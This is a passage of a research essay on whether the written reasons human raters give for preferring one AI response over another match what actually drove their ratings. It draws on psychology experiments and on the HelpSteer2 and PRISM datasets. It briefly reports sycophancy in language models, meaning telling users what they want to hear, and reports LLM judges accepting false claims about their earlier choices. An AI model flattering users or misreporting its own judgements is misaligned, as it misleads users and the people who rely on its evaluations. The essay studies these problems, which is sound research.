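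The experiment shows that people can write a normal-looking rationale for a response they rejected, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the writer remembers why they made the choice. It doesn't show that explanations of ordinary choices are equally unreliable. Nobody swaps responses in normal rating work, and seeing the response they chose may remind raters of their real reason. The experiment measures how people explain a choice after being misled about it, so the 21% can't be converted into a rate of confabulation for raters who weren't misled.

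The 91% figure is also not an error rate for ratings, because Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen. A system that stored the first click would still have the original rating. Wu separately trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, so developers could easily miss the damage. However, the human experiment doesn't show that 10% of ordinary labels are wrong.

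Wu also tried the same trick on 15 language models acting as judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the opposite response. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. But their earlier explanations were still in the conversation, so a model could detect the false claim by rereading them. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The human participants had likewise not written down any reasons before the swap.

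### Whether writing a reason changes the rating

In Wu's experiment, the explanation came after the choice. If raters look for reasons before they rate, the search might change the rating. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this. They held that putting thoughts into words leaves thinking unchanged when people only voice what they are already attending to, but alters it when the instructions make them attend to something else, as asking for reasons can easily do. Russo and colleagues found that even ordinary thinking aloud altered accuracy in two of their four tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles.

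Writing down reasons for a judgement can make it worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, while a control group rated them without analyzing their reasons. The control group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for the group that gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people thought of features that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to fit.

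Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since there is nothing wrong with liking a jam that experts dislike. In a 1993 study, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson and colleagues instead used students' own later opinions as the standard, which makes the result harder to dismiss. They let students choose a poster to take home. Among those who first wrote about their reasons, 36% chose a humorous poster over an art print, compared with 5% of the control group. A few weeks later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group.

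Crowdsourcing research suggests the opposite. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), Tyler McDonnell and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgments of whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Asking workers to support their judgments with an excerpt from the page made the judgments more reliable and added almost no time for experienced workers.

The difference between the tasks may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. A worker who must find a supporting passage has to read the page, and the passage bears directly on whether the page is relevant. Someone rating jam has no such passage to find, and may be able to describe its texture even if texture matters little to how much they enjoy it. Rating AI responses involves both kinds of judgement. Asking for evidence will probably improve ratings of factual accuracy, because it makes raters check. Asking why one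 bedtime story is more charming than another could push raters towards whatever is easiest to describe, such as a clear moral or a tidy ending. None of these three studies tested raters of AI responses, and the jam and poster studies were small, so this division is a guess, though I think a well-motivated one.

The order of rating and writing therefore affects how to interpret both. If the rater rates first and cannot go back, writing the rationale cannot change the rating, but the rater has to reconstruct the reasons from memory and may confabulate. If the rater writes first, the stated reasons may influence the rating. The rationale may then describe the rating more accurately, but only because the rating has moved towards it. Something like this seems to have led people in the poster study to choose posters they later liked less.

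Even under a strict rate-first rule, having to explain a choice can influence the rating. Raters who know they will have to justify a choice can prepare for it while reading, and may prefer the response that is easier to defend. Explanations can also affect later ratings. Wu cites a study in which participants were misled about which faces they had chosen, and the false choices carried over into their later ones. The false belief alone might have caused this, but a rater who has just praised one response for its clear list of steps could plausibly look for lists in the next pair.

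### Whether reading a model's reasons changes the rating

Raters may also read reasons written by someone else, such as a model's critique shown in a rating tool. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how such text affects judgments of common sense. The study used 100 questions from two benchmarks, each with the correct answer and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the plausibility of each answer. People rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for, the argument against, or both. The study compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 earlier ones made without arguments.

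For one question, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the correct answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms. Arguments of this kind lowered the average rating of correct answers from about 4.1 to 2.7 on one benchmark and from about 4.4 to 3.3 on the other, although they only raised possibilities without giving evidence for them.

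Arguments in favor of an answer raised the ratings of incorrect answers by a little under half a point but lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible. When raters read arguments both for and against an answer, they still rated correct answers 0.75 and 0.65 points lower than with no arguments.

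The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters might explain part of these changes. Comparing ratings made after arguments for and against an answer avoids that problem, because both sets were new. On the first benchmark, the text people read before rating clearly affected their ratings of correct answers, which averaged 3.84 after an argument for them and 2.72 after an argument against them.

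This kind of influence is sometimes good. If a critique points out a real error that the rater might have missed in a long response, the rating should change. Palta and colleagues' results are a warning about critiques that merely sound convincing. If a rater sees one before rating, the rating partly measures the critique's persuasiveness, and the rationale may repeat the critique's points. If the critique appears only after the rater has submitted a rating, it can't affect that rating, but the rater can still borrow from it to explain a choice made without it.

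## Why written reasons lean towards respectable ones

Experiments on people who had a reason to look fair suggest that when people misreport their reasons, they mostly give respectable ones, meaning reasons they expect their reader or employer to approve of or the guidelines to support. For example, a rater might write "accurate" when length had moved the rating. Averaging over many raters would cancel random errors, but it won't remove this tendency if most raters share it.

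### Hiring criteria that fit the favored candidate

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions decisions influenced by a candidate's gender or race. Participants justified these decisions by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

*Divided Minds, Divided Morals* (Payne and Cameron, 2015) describes a study in which participants chose someone for a stereotypically male job, construction foreman. Two candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. The experimenters randomly varied which of the two was a man and which was a woman. Most participants chose the man. They generally gave education as the reason, but when the woman was better educated, they gave experience.

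Each of these explanations looks reasonable on its own, since education and experience both matter in a foreman. The bias shows up only when the groups are compared, because the résumés were the same except for the candidates' genders. For the same reason, the study can't be used to identify which participants were biased. Some who cited experience would presumably have cited it for a woman too.

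This is harder to correct than the translation in the reporting model, where each driver appears under other names at fixed rates, because here the name changed with the candidates. Similarly, a rater who likes a friendly tone could call the friendlier response "thorough" when it is longer and "concise" when it is shorter. How often those words appear would then depend more on how length and friendliness happened to be paired than on what the rater values.

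Norton and colleagues claim that people who do this appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. Part of the evidence is that participants who had justified decisions in this way were worse at remembering the criteria they had used. Payne and Cameron take this as a sign that the justification affects private thinking, not only public performance. The evidence is indirect, though, because someone who knowingly chose a convenient reason might also forget it quickly.

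*Constructed Criteria* supports the main finding with three further studies of gender-stereotypical jobs. Participants redefined what the job required to match the credentials of the applicant whose gender they wanted, rather than seeing different strengths in the men and women. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, which suggests that the shifting criteria helped produce the biased choice and weren't just an excuse made up afterwards. If so, when someone explains a choice by saying "he had more experience", experience may really have carried more weight in that decision, but only because a man had it.

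Such studies also need a bias for participants to explain, and hiring simulations don't always find one.

### Neutral reasons for removing a juror

A peremptory challenge lets an American lawyer remove a prospective juror without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court prohibited peremptory challenges based on race. A lawyer suspected of making one must offer a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The judge is in much the same position as a developer who reads a rationale to find out why a rater gave a rating.

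Sommers and Norton (2007) tested the assumptions behind this procedure in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*. Participants decided which of two prospective jurors to remove, one familiar with police misconduct and the other skeptical about statistics. The jurors' race influenced the decisions, but participants rarely mentioned it. According to the legal article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, 96% gave the familiarity or the skepticism as their most important reason.

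The 96% figure includes participants who would have removed the same juror whatever the juror's race, and whose neutral reason may have been the real one, so it is not a rate of dishonesty. It is informative because race shifted the group's decisions while almost nobody put it first among their reasons.

The participants included practicing attorneys and students, but none faced a real judge, so they had little to lose by being candid. Sommers and Norton concluded that people "are loath to admit to the influence of race" even when they don't know about the *Batson* restrictions. General social disapproval therefore seems to be enough to keep race out of people's stated reasons, without a specific rule or penalty. But "loath to admit" implies that participants knew about the influence, which their written reasons can't establish. Someone who sincerely believed they were worried about a juror's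 view of the police would have written the same thing as someone hiding a racial motive.

### The magazine with the swimsuit issue

Time's *Reading Swimsuit Issues "For the Articles"* describes an experiment from Chance and Norton's *I read Playboy for the articles* in which male college students chose between two sports magazines, one of which had a swimsuit issue. The experimenters varied whether the swimsuit magazine had longer articles or covered more sports. Nearly three quarters of the students chose the swimsuit magazine. They said they wanted longer articles when it had longer ones, and shorter articles when it had shorter ones. Mercier (2009), in a post also titled *I read Playboy for the articles*, notes that they also tended to rate whichever feature it was stronger on as the most important.

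The result fits the hiring studies but adds little support for them. The press report *How people make up good reasons for bad behaviour* gives the sample as 23 students, so only about 17 chose the swimsuit magazine. The reversal in their reasons is based on perhaps eight or nine people in each version.

In an online discussion of Chance and Norton's work, Chance wrote that no outside observer could know whether a particular student chose the magazine for the articles, and that perhaps the student couldn't either. Mercier defended making excuses, arguing that people who feel obliged to justify themselves may avoid some choices because they can't think of a justification. Chance answered that people keep most rationalizations to themselves, so nobody contradicts them, and that many are hard to disprove anyway. Writing a rationale down lets others see it, but it can still be hard to disprove.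 A supervisor can check a rater's claim that a response exceeds a character limit, but has no similar way to check a claim that it is "more engaging".

In all three experiments, participants had two acceptable criteria that favored different options. If the woman had been ahead on both education and experience, a participant who wanted the man would have found it much harder to give a respectable reason. Likewise, respectable reasons for preferring one AI response to another are probably most misleading when each response has some merit, and least misleading when one contains an obvious error.

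The experiments may still exaggerate the problem for rating work, because most people would be far more embarrassed to say that race influenced them than that they preferred a longer answer. Much of the pressure to hide a preference for features like length would have to come from the job itself.

### What the job adds

A paid rater writes for someone who can decide whether to give them more work, so the safest rationale is one that nobody will question. HelpSteer3-Preference removed underperforming raters, and researchers can exclude Prolific workers based on their approval rates.

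HelpSteer2-Preference shows how raters learn which reasons are acceptable. Wang and colleagues published the guidelines, but their account of the data collection doesn't mention rejected work, so it is unclear how much pressure these raters felt. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, assigned each pair of responses to three to five people. Each rater first scored both responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice. Raters therefore wrote their explanations just after spending several minutes thinking in terms of five approved qualities.

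The guidelines gave raters four priorities, in this order:

1. Instruction following
2. Correctness
3. Formatting
4. Clarity

When two priorities conflicted, raters had to favor the higher one. They also had to penalize verbosity, prefer responses that pushed back on a false premise, and choose the shorter response if two were otherwise tied.

Wang and colleagues gave raters little guidance on how to write the justification and didn't tell them to leave anything out, but the rules for choosing a rating could still affect the reasons. Raters could choose "slightly better" for a minor difference or a personal preference. "Much better" was for cases such as a factual error, a missed instruction or a major difference in readability. Under these rules, a rater who loved one of two stories because it was funny would have to lower the rating or find a weightier reason.

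A ranked list of criteria leaves raters less room to switch between them than the hiring participants had, because a rater can't put clarity above correctness to favor the response they like. But the criteria still overlap. The guidelines count an incomplete answer as less correct and a needlessly wordy one as less clear, so a rater can defend a long response as "more complete" and a short one as "clearer".

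The worked examples in the guidelines may make the first of these defenses more familiar to raters. In one, a long response about photosynthesis is preferred to a short one, partly because it "gives additional facts". In another, a slightly longer response about renewable energy is preferred because of its "additional information". These may well be good reasons for those choices, but they also show raters an acceptable way to describe a response that happens to be longer.

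Wang and colleagues gave raters no option for a tie, to make them look more closely at small differences, although raters could declare both responses invalid. A rater who saw no real difference therefore had to pick a response and explain the choice. Some wrote that the two were equal anyway. The team later dropped the 7.6% of justifications that stated no preference, including some that called the responses equal, because training a judge model requires text in a standard format. This was a sensible engineering decision, but it removed some of the most candid explanations.

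### Explaining a score and explaining a choice

The form of the question also affects which reasons seem relevant. Bansal and colleagues asked raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness both when they scored one response and when they compared two. The scores and choices still often disagreed, and the responses in those pairs seemed closer in quality than those in consistent pairs. When two responses are close, a small change in what the rater attends to can change the winner. A rater might honestly cite a response's detail to explain giving it a high score, then cite accuracy to explain choosing the other response in a comparison.

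Explaining a choice also draws attention to differences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 83% of the sentences that stated a preference mentioned both responses. A quality that both responses share can't explain why one is better, however much the rater cares about it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why few justifications mentioned coherence. Almost all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

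Raters may seldom mention a quality such as coherence because responses seldom differ in it. They might still reject an incoherent response immediately. In the reporting model, a feature's contribution depends on its weight and on how much the two responses differ in it, and a count of stated reasons doesn't separate these two factors.

### What the HelpSteer2 raters wrote

Wang and colleagues analyzed 6,618 justifications, one for each comparison. They first searched for words associated with the five attributes and found words about correctness in 12.9% of the justifications, helpfulness in 11.0% and verbosity in 4.0%. When they asked a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, whether each justification discussed a given attribute, the figures rose to 61.4% for correctness, 77.5% for helpfulness and 23.6% for verbosity. A later word search by the HelpSteer3 team put correctness at 67.7%,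 so estimates for a single quality in one dataset can differ fivefold depending on the counting method.

The team also looked for influences outside the five attributes by having Nemotron check each justification for 24 other factors. These factors came from an earlier study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear.

| Group of factors | Share of justifications | Most common factors in the group |
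|---|---|---|
| Close to the five attributes | 90.1% | Informative (63.7%), well written (38.0%), relevant (36.7%) |
| Stylistic | 5.9% | Engaging (2.7%), friendly (1.4%) |
| Sycophantic | 1.4% | Matching the prompt's writing style (1.0%), agreeing with views stated in the prompt (0.3%) |

Most of the sycophantic group concerns writing style. Agreement with the user's stated views appears in only about 20 of the 6,618 justifications, and agreement with views the prompt merely implied appears in about two.

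Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidance got raters to focus on the substance of the responses. But raters could also have been influenced by style and flattery without writing this down, which would make their justifications less reliable for training.

### Two explanations for a small count

The list of factors came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied what predicted people's choices and found that they were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. In the HelpSteer2 analysis, Wang and colleagues looked at what people wrote. They accept that earlier work found substantial effects of stylistic and sycophantic factors on human judgments. They found that raters rarely mention such factors, which neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result.

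Agreement probably mattered less in HelpSteer2-Preference. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's preference data, in which the person talking to the model also chose between its responses. The HelpSteer2 raters judged prompts and responses that came from elsewhere, so a response that flattered the user usually didn't flatter the rater. They also had explicit instructions to reward correctness and to look up facts when unsure. Nisbett and Wilson expected people trained in explicit rules to explain their judgments fairly accurately, which is another reason to trust these raters' explanations.

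However, the same guidelines would also discourage raters from mentioning agreement. Raters told to prefer responses that push back on false premises would know that "it agreed with the user" was a poor reason. The instruction could have reduced the influence of agreement, made raters less willing to report it, or both, and either effect would reduce the number of mentions.

As in the reporting model, a low count can come from a weak influence or from a strong one that raters seldom report. Agreement would appear in 0.3% of justifications if it swayed 0.3% of choices and raters always reported it, but also if it swayed 6% of choices and raters reported it only 5% of the time. A reporting rate that low isn't absurd, since participants in the jury experiment rarely mentioned race, although race is a much more sensitive subject.

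How often raters mention agreement also depends on how many prompts state an opinion for the response to agree with. Many don't, such as a request for the benefits of renewable energy. If only one prompt in twenty did, an overall mention rate of 0.3% would mean a rate of 6% among those prompts. Wang and colleagues report mentions as a share of all justifications, so their figure can understate how often raters mentioned agreement when the prompt stated an opinion.

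The way the team selected justifications probably lowered the count further. For each comparison, it randomly chose one justification from the raters whose preference matched the overall result. This excluded raters who disagreed with the majority, as well as comparisons with an overall result of zero, since no rater could choose zero. These are the close or disputed cases that personal taste is most likely to decide.

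Other influences could be hidden in the 90.1%. "Informative" and "well written" are impressions, and the participants in PRISM tended to find longer responses more informative. A friendly response may likewise seem well written. Nemotron's labels recorded only whether a justification discussed a factor, so they don't show whether "informative" referred to a useful fact or to the response's length. They also don't separate praise from criticism, so a complaint that a response was too friendly would count as a mention of friendliness, just as a compliment would.

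The analysis could not have detected some influences on raters, such as any effect of response order. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favored whichever response they read last. None of the 24 factors concerns position, and a rater would be unlikely to write "because it came second".

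The ratings can provide evidence that is missing from the written reasons. If agreement with the user swayed the raters, responses that agree should win more often than equally accurate ones that don't, whatever reasons the raters gave.

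## How closely stated reasons match measured weights

A researcher could use the HelpSteer2 ratings to estimate how much agreement with the user mattered to raters, then compare that estimate with how often they mentioned such agreement. Psychologists have made such comparisons for more than fifty years. Some found that people know the weights behind their judgments only roughly, and others that people know them well. Much of the difference in findings seems to come from what the researchers compared.

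### Policy capturing

Psychologists use a method called policy capturing to measure a person's policy, meaning the weights they give to different features when they make judgments. The researcher collects many of the person's judgments of cases whose features vary, then uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce them. The person separately reports how much each feature mattered, and the researcher compares the reported weights with the measured ones.

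Suppose a rater scores many responses. Half are long and half are short, and half of each kind contain an error. The rater's average scores are:

| | With an error | Without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 58 |
| Long | 52 | 70 |

Length adds 12 points in both columns, and the absence of an error adds 18 in both rows. Length therefore has 40% of the measured weight and accuracy has 60%. A rater who divides 100 points into 10 for length and 90 for accuracy ranks the two correctly but understates length by 30 points. Simple averages are enough here because every combination is equally common. Regression can estimate the weights when there are many features and some of them tend to occur together.

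When there are more features, researchers often summarize the match as the correlation between a person's reported weights and their measured weights. It is 1 if the reported weights rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

A low correlation can have causes other than poor self-knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that the person may have judged inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the person reported. If every error in the example were trivial, avoiding one might add only 3 points. A rater who still reported that accuracy mattered most could be describing their standards in general, but their answer would wrongly count as poor self-knowledge in the comparison.

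### Stating a policy and recognizing one

The early evidence was mixed. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, found that the weights people report only partly match the weights recovered from their judgments. But Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that judges could recognize their own policies. This fits Dhami and Mumpower's point that people are better at picking out their own weights than at stating them. A person may not know whether to give size 40 points or 60, but immediately see that a policy based almost entirely on price isn't theirs. Similarly, a rater who never mentioned a preference for long responses in a rationale might recognize it in a description of their ratings.

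In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also included other doctors' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted statistically to their decisions, so remembering their own statements gave them no detectable advantage. This is some evidence against the possible objection that people recognize a policy only because they remember stating something like it. But with only 32 doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage, and the two success rates would also be similar if the doctors were bad at both tasks.

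The older studies may have made people look less self-aware than they are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that earlier researchers mostly tested small groups of undergraduates and assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Many people use shortcuts instead, such as choosing the larger home and ignoring everything else. A method based on weighted sums can make an accurate report from such a person look wrong.

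### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another study, participants chose between real movies described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and then had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts. The researchers fitted a set of models to each participant's choices and found that only 40% had used the full weighted sum.

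Correlations between reported and measured weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

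These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices much as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how well they worked out that person's weights. These observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers' own. The choosers therefore knew something that the observers couldn't work out from the choices. That knowledge might have come from introspection or from other private knowledge, such as remembering how much they had hated living in a small apartment. Participants with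 more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against the second possibility.

Raters of AI responses face a harder task than the participants in these studies, who saw every attribute in its own row. A rater sees two texts, in which attributes such as word count are not listed separately. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. They had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. Participants were also reporting preferences, such as wanting a bigger kitchen, that few people would be embarrassed to admit.

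The reported weights also came from scales that named all nine attributes. Participants first described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues did not analyze those descriptions. The results are good evidence that people can answer a direct question about a visible attribute, but a rater with an empty text box has to think of the attribute unprompted.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about introspection did not predict who would be accurate. A developer probably couldn't find insightful raters by asking people how self-aware they are.

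### The PRISM dataset

PRISM allows a similar comparison for AI responses. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to rate how important various qualities in an AI model were to them, such as producing "factual and informative responses". Most then held about six conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike the HelpSteer2 raters, these participants had no guidelines describing a good response.

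After each conversation, participants scored the perceived quality of their preferred opening response and their reasons for choosing it, as described earlier. The statements they scored came in pairs, such as "The response was well-written" and "I chose this response because it was well-written". They then wrote an open comment, which averaged 29 words.

The "reasons" in analyses of PRISM are slider ratings of seven named qualities: values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. Participants also wrote open comments about what was good, bad or missing in the conversation and what would have been ideal. These comments are not quite rationales, because Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants to write down why they had preferred one response to another.

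### What participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues' analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 opening responses from 21 models. They measured twelve features of each response and fitted this equation:

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect absorbs everything that responses to the same prompt share, such as the topic and the participant's tendency to score high or low. The model effect absorbs any general advantage of the model that wrote the response, and the position effect absorbs any general advantage of the response's place on the screen. Each weight then describes how the ratings of responses to the same prompt differ when one feature differs and the other eleven stay the same.

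Seven of the features were text measures of the seven surveyed qualities. The other five had no counterpart in the survey.

| Feature | Surveyed quality | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-offs and repetition | Fluency | 1.58 |
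| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases marking different viewpoints | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive tone | None | 0.19 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | None | 0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest association with ratings, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write about 50 words to keep length from affecting preferences. The association was still modest: a one-standard-deviation difference in length corresponded to about a tenth of the 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest scores in a typical conversation. Together, the twelve features and the model and position effects explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations.

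Flattery, measured by counting phrases such as "great question" and "you are right", had almost no weight. This measure would miss a response that agreed with the user's opinion without using such phrases, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier research on sycophancy.

The figure for length is an association, and longer responses may have scored higher because they were better. Participants rewarded length more when they had written a longer prompt or chosen a controversial topic, which makes sense if those requests needed fuller answers. But in later turns, when participants compared two responses from the same model, an extra standard deviation of length was still associated with a score 1.84 points higher. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same participants, fine-tuned models wrote responses about 297 characters longer than a baseline of about 879. This is consistent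 with people preferring longer responses, although fine-tuning also made the responses more specific.

### What the sliders captured

The participants' reasons were only weakly related to the features in the table. When the preferred response scored one standard deviation higher than the alternatives on the text measure of a quality, participants rated that quality only 0.031 standard deviations more important to their choice. For length, the figure was 0.045. When Chen and colleagues accounted for perceptions, these figures fell to the 0.013 and 0.026 given earlier, compared with 0.55 for the matching perception.

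The 0.045 means only that participants gave slightly more importance to qualities such as factuality when they had preferred a longer response. It does not measure whether they knew that length influenced them, because no slider let them report it. A developer who had only the slider data would learn that participants valued fluency and helpfulness, which both averaged 82.6 out of 100 as reasons, but not that length predicted ratings better than any text measure of a surveyed quality.

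The importance ratings from the initial survey raise the same difficulty. Participants who rated factuality highly should have rewarded factual responses more than other participants did. Whether they appear to have done so depends on how researchers measure factuality. Chen and colleagues tried three methods for each quality.

With the text measures, participants' priorities made no difference on average: placing one standard deviation more importance on a quality changed the weight on the matching feature by 0.00 rating points. The figure rose to 0.33 when Chen and colleagues replaced each text measure with the mix of all twelve features that best predicted how participants perceived the quality. It was 0.85 with the third method, which used other participants' perceptions of the model that had written the response, so people who cared more about factuality gave relatively higher ratings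 to models that others found factual.

The relationship does not seem to arise only because some models are better at everything, although the averages for the seven qualities were strongly correlated across models (mean correlation 0.92). The relationship disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with other people's perceptions of a different quality, such as factuality with creativity. When the priority and perception concerned the same quality, it remained, at 0.29, after they removed the general quality that all seven perceptions shared.

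People's stated priorities look meaningful when compared with other people's perceptions, but a researcher who used only the text measures would have concluded that those priorities were meaningless. The perceptions may do better partly because they are averaged over many people, which reduces noise. The intermediate figure of 0.33 was not reliably different from either of the other two.

Kirk and colleagues had already noted that participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave later, and they suggested several causes besides poor self-knowledge. A participant might care about safety but never raise a topic where it mattered, or might think none of the four responses was safe. Either would weaken the correlation even if the original survey answer was true.

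### What participants wrote about length

Some participants brought up length themselves. In a free-text box in the initial survey, several asked for "short", "concise" or "blunt" responses. In the comments after conversations, the most common adjectives were "helpful" and "informative", but some people also asked for shorter blocks of text or more detail. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find such requests, and found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses and 7% for shorter ones.

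Participants who asked more often for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The fitted estimate implies that the weight would be 6.16 points lower for someone who asked for shorter responses in all their other conversations than for someone who never mentioned length, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Few participants were nearly that consistent, and a difference of one standard deviation in how often they asked corresponded to a 0.78-point difference in the weight. When Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, the difference was still 0.68 points.

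The comment about the same conversation most resembles a written rationale, and it had no detectable link with the weight on length in that conversation (estimate −0.39 points, standard error 0.63).

Part of the reason may be that a single comment is a noisier sign of someone's taste than several comments together. The comments also covered the whole conversation, while the ratings covered only its opening responses. Participants may also have asked for something they had not rewarded. Someone might give the longest response the top score because it was the most complete, then complain that it was too long. The comment would be sincere about what the person wanted but misleading about how they rated that response.

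The rules also missed about four fifths of the requests that an independent coder found in a sample of comments. They overlooked indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. Of the requests the rules did find, the coder judged about three quarters to be genuine. Better coding could reveal a link within conversations, but it could also change the estimates across conversations.

For now, the comments look more useful for learning a person's lasting taste than for explaining one rating, but even then the gain was tiny. A model with no information about individual participants ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding information from a person's other conversations (requests about length and comments on formatting and refusals) improved this by 0.13 percentage points. Adding the reason sliders produced no detectable improvement. A better general model with no personal information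 gained 1.11 points.

### Rival explanations

The text measures are crude, which probably explains much of the weak link between reasons and features. For example, a response with three invented dates can score higher on the factuality measure than a correct explanation with no dates. That measure barely tracked perceived factuality, and the measures for helpfulness and safety did no better. Only the fluency and diversity measures clearly tracked the matching perceptions, at 0.09 and 0.08. The figure of 0.031 is therefore weak evidence that people's reasons were wrong.

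The low figure for length may simply reflect the lack of a slider for it. Crude measurement can't explain the figure, because counting words measures length accurately.

A halo effect, in which overall liking raises the scores for individual qualities, could explain only part of why reasons followed perceptions so closely. If it explained everything, every perception would predict every reason about equally well. Chen and colleagues found that the perception of a quality predicted the reason for that same quality at between 0.20 and 0.58, while the average for the other qualities was between 0.00 and 0.07. Participants were also willing to praise a response for a quality without treating it as a reason. They gave their preferred responses an average of 85 for safety but rated safety's importance to the choice at only 72.

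A halo effect could still have shaped raters' perceptions. If raters liked a response for its length and therefore saw it as more factual, that perception would still be linked specifically to the matching reason, but length would be the original cause.

The timing and wording of the questions are a harder problem, because participants scored their perceptions and reasons together, after the choice. Chen and colleagues' finding about priorities avoids this problem, because participants stated their priorities before the conversations and the perceptions came from other people. The finding suggests that words like "factual" mean something consistent to participants, but it does not test whether the reasons they gave for a particular choice were true.

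Participants may also know their own weights poorly, but PRISM is badly suited to testing this. Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices from each person to measure individual weights, while the typical PRISM participant had six conversations. Chen and colleagues simulated data in which participants differed in how much they valued length, and estimates from the two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.044. By the usual formula for reliability, even participants who knew their own weights perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.29 between reported and estimated weights.

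The data therefore support a mismatch of measures as part of the explanation and count against a halo effect as the full explanation. Participants may still have reconstructed their reasons after choosing, or not known how much length influenced their choices. The requests for shorter and longer responses suggest that at least some people knew which they preferred. To find out how many did, Chen and colleagues propose asking people about concrete features and abstract qualities in the same format before they rate anything, and collecting many more judgments from each person.

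## What a model learns when it is trained on rationales

When raters choose a response for its length but write "more accurate" as their reason, a judge trained on their ratings and rationales could learn to check accuracy, or it could learn to prefer long responses and call them accurate. Which it learns depends partly on whether it writes its rationale before or after its verdict and on what the training rewards.

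### Rationale first or verdict first

Let x stand for the prompt and the two responses, c for the judge's written critique and v for its verdict. If the judge writes the critique first, the probability of its whole output is

P(c, v | x) = P(c | x) × P(v | x, c)

Here P(c | x) is the probability of writing that critique after reading the responses, and P(v | x, c) is the probability of the verdict once the critique is written.

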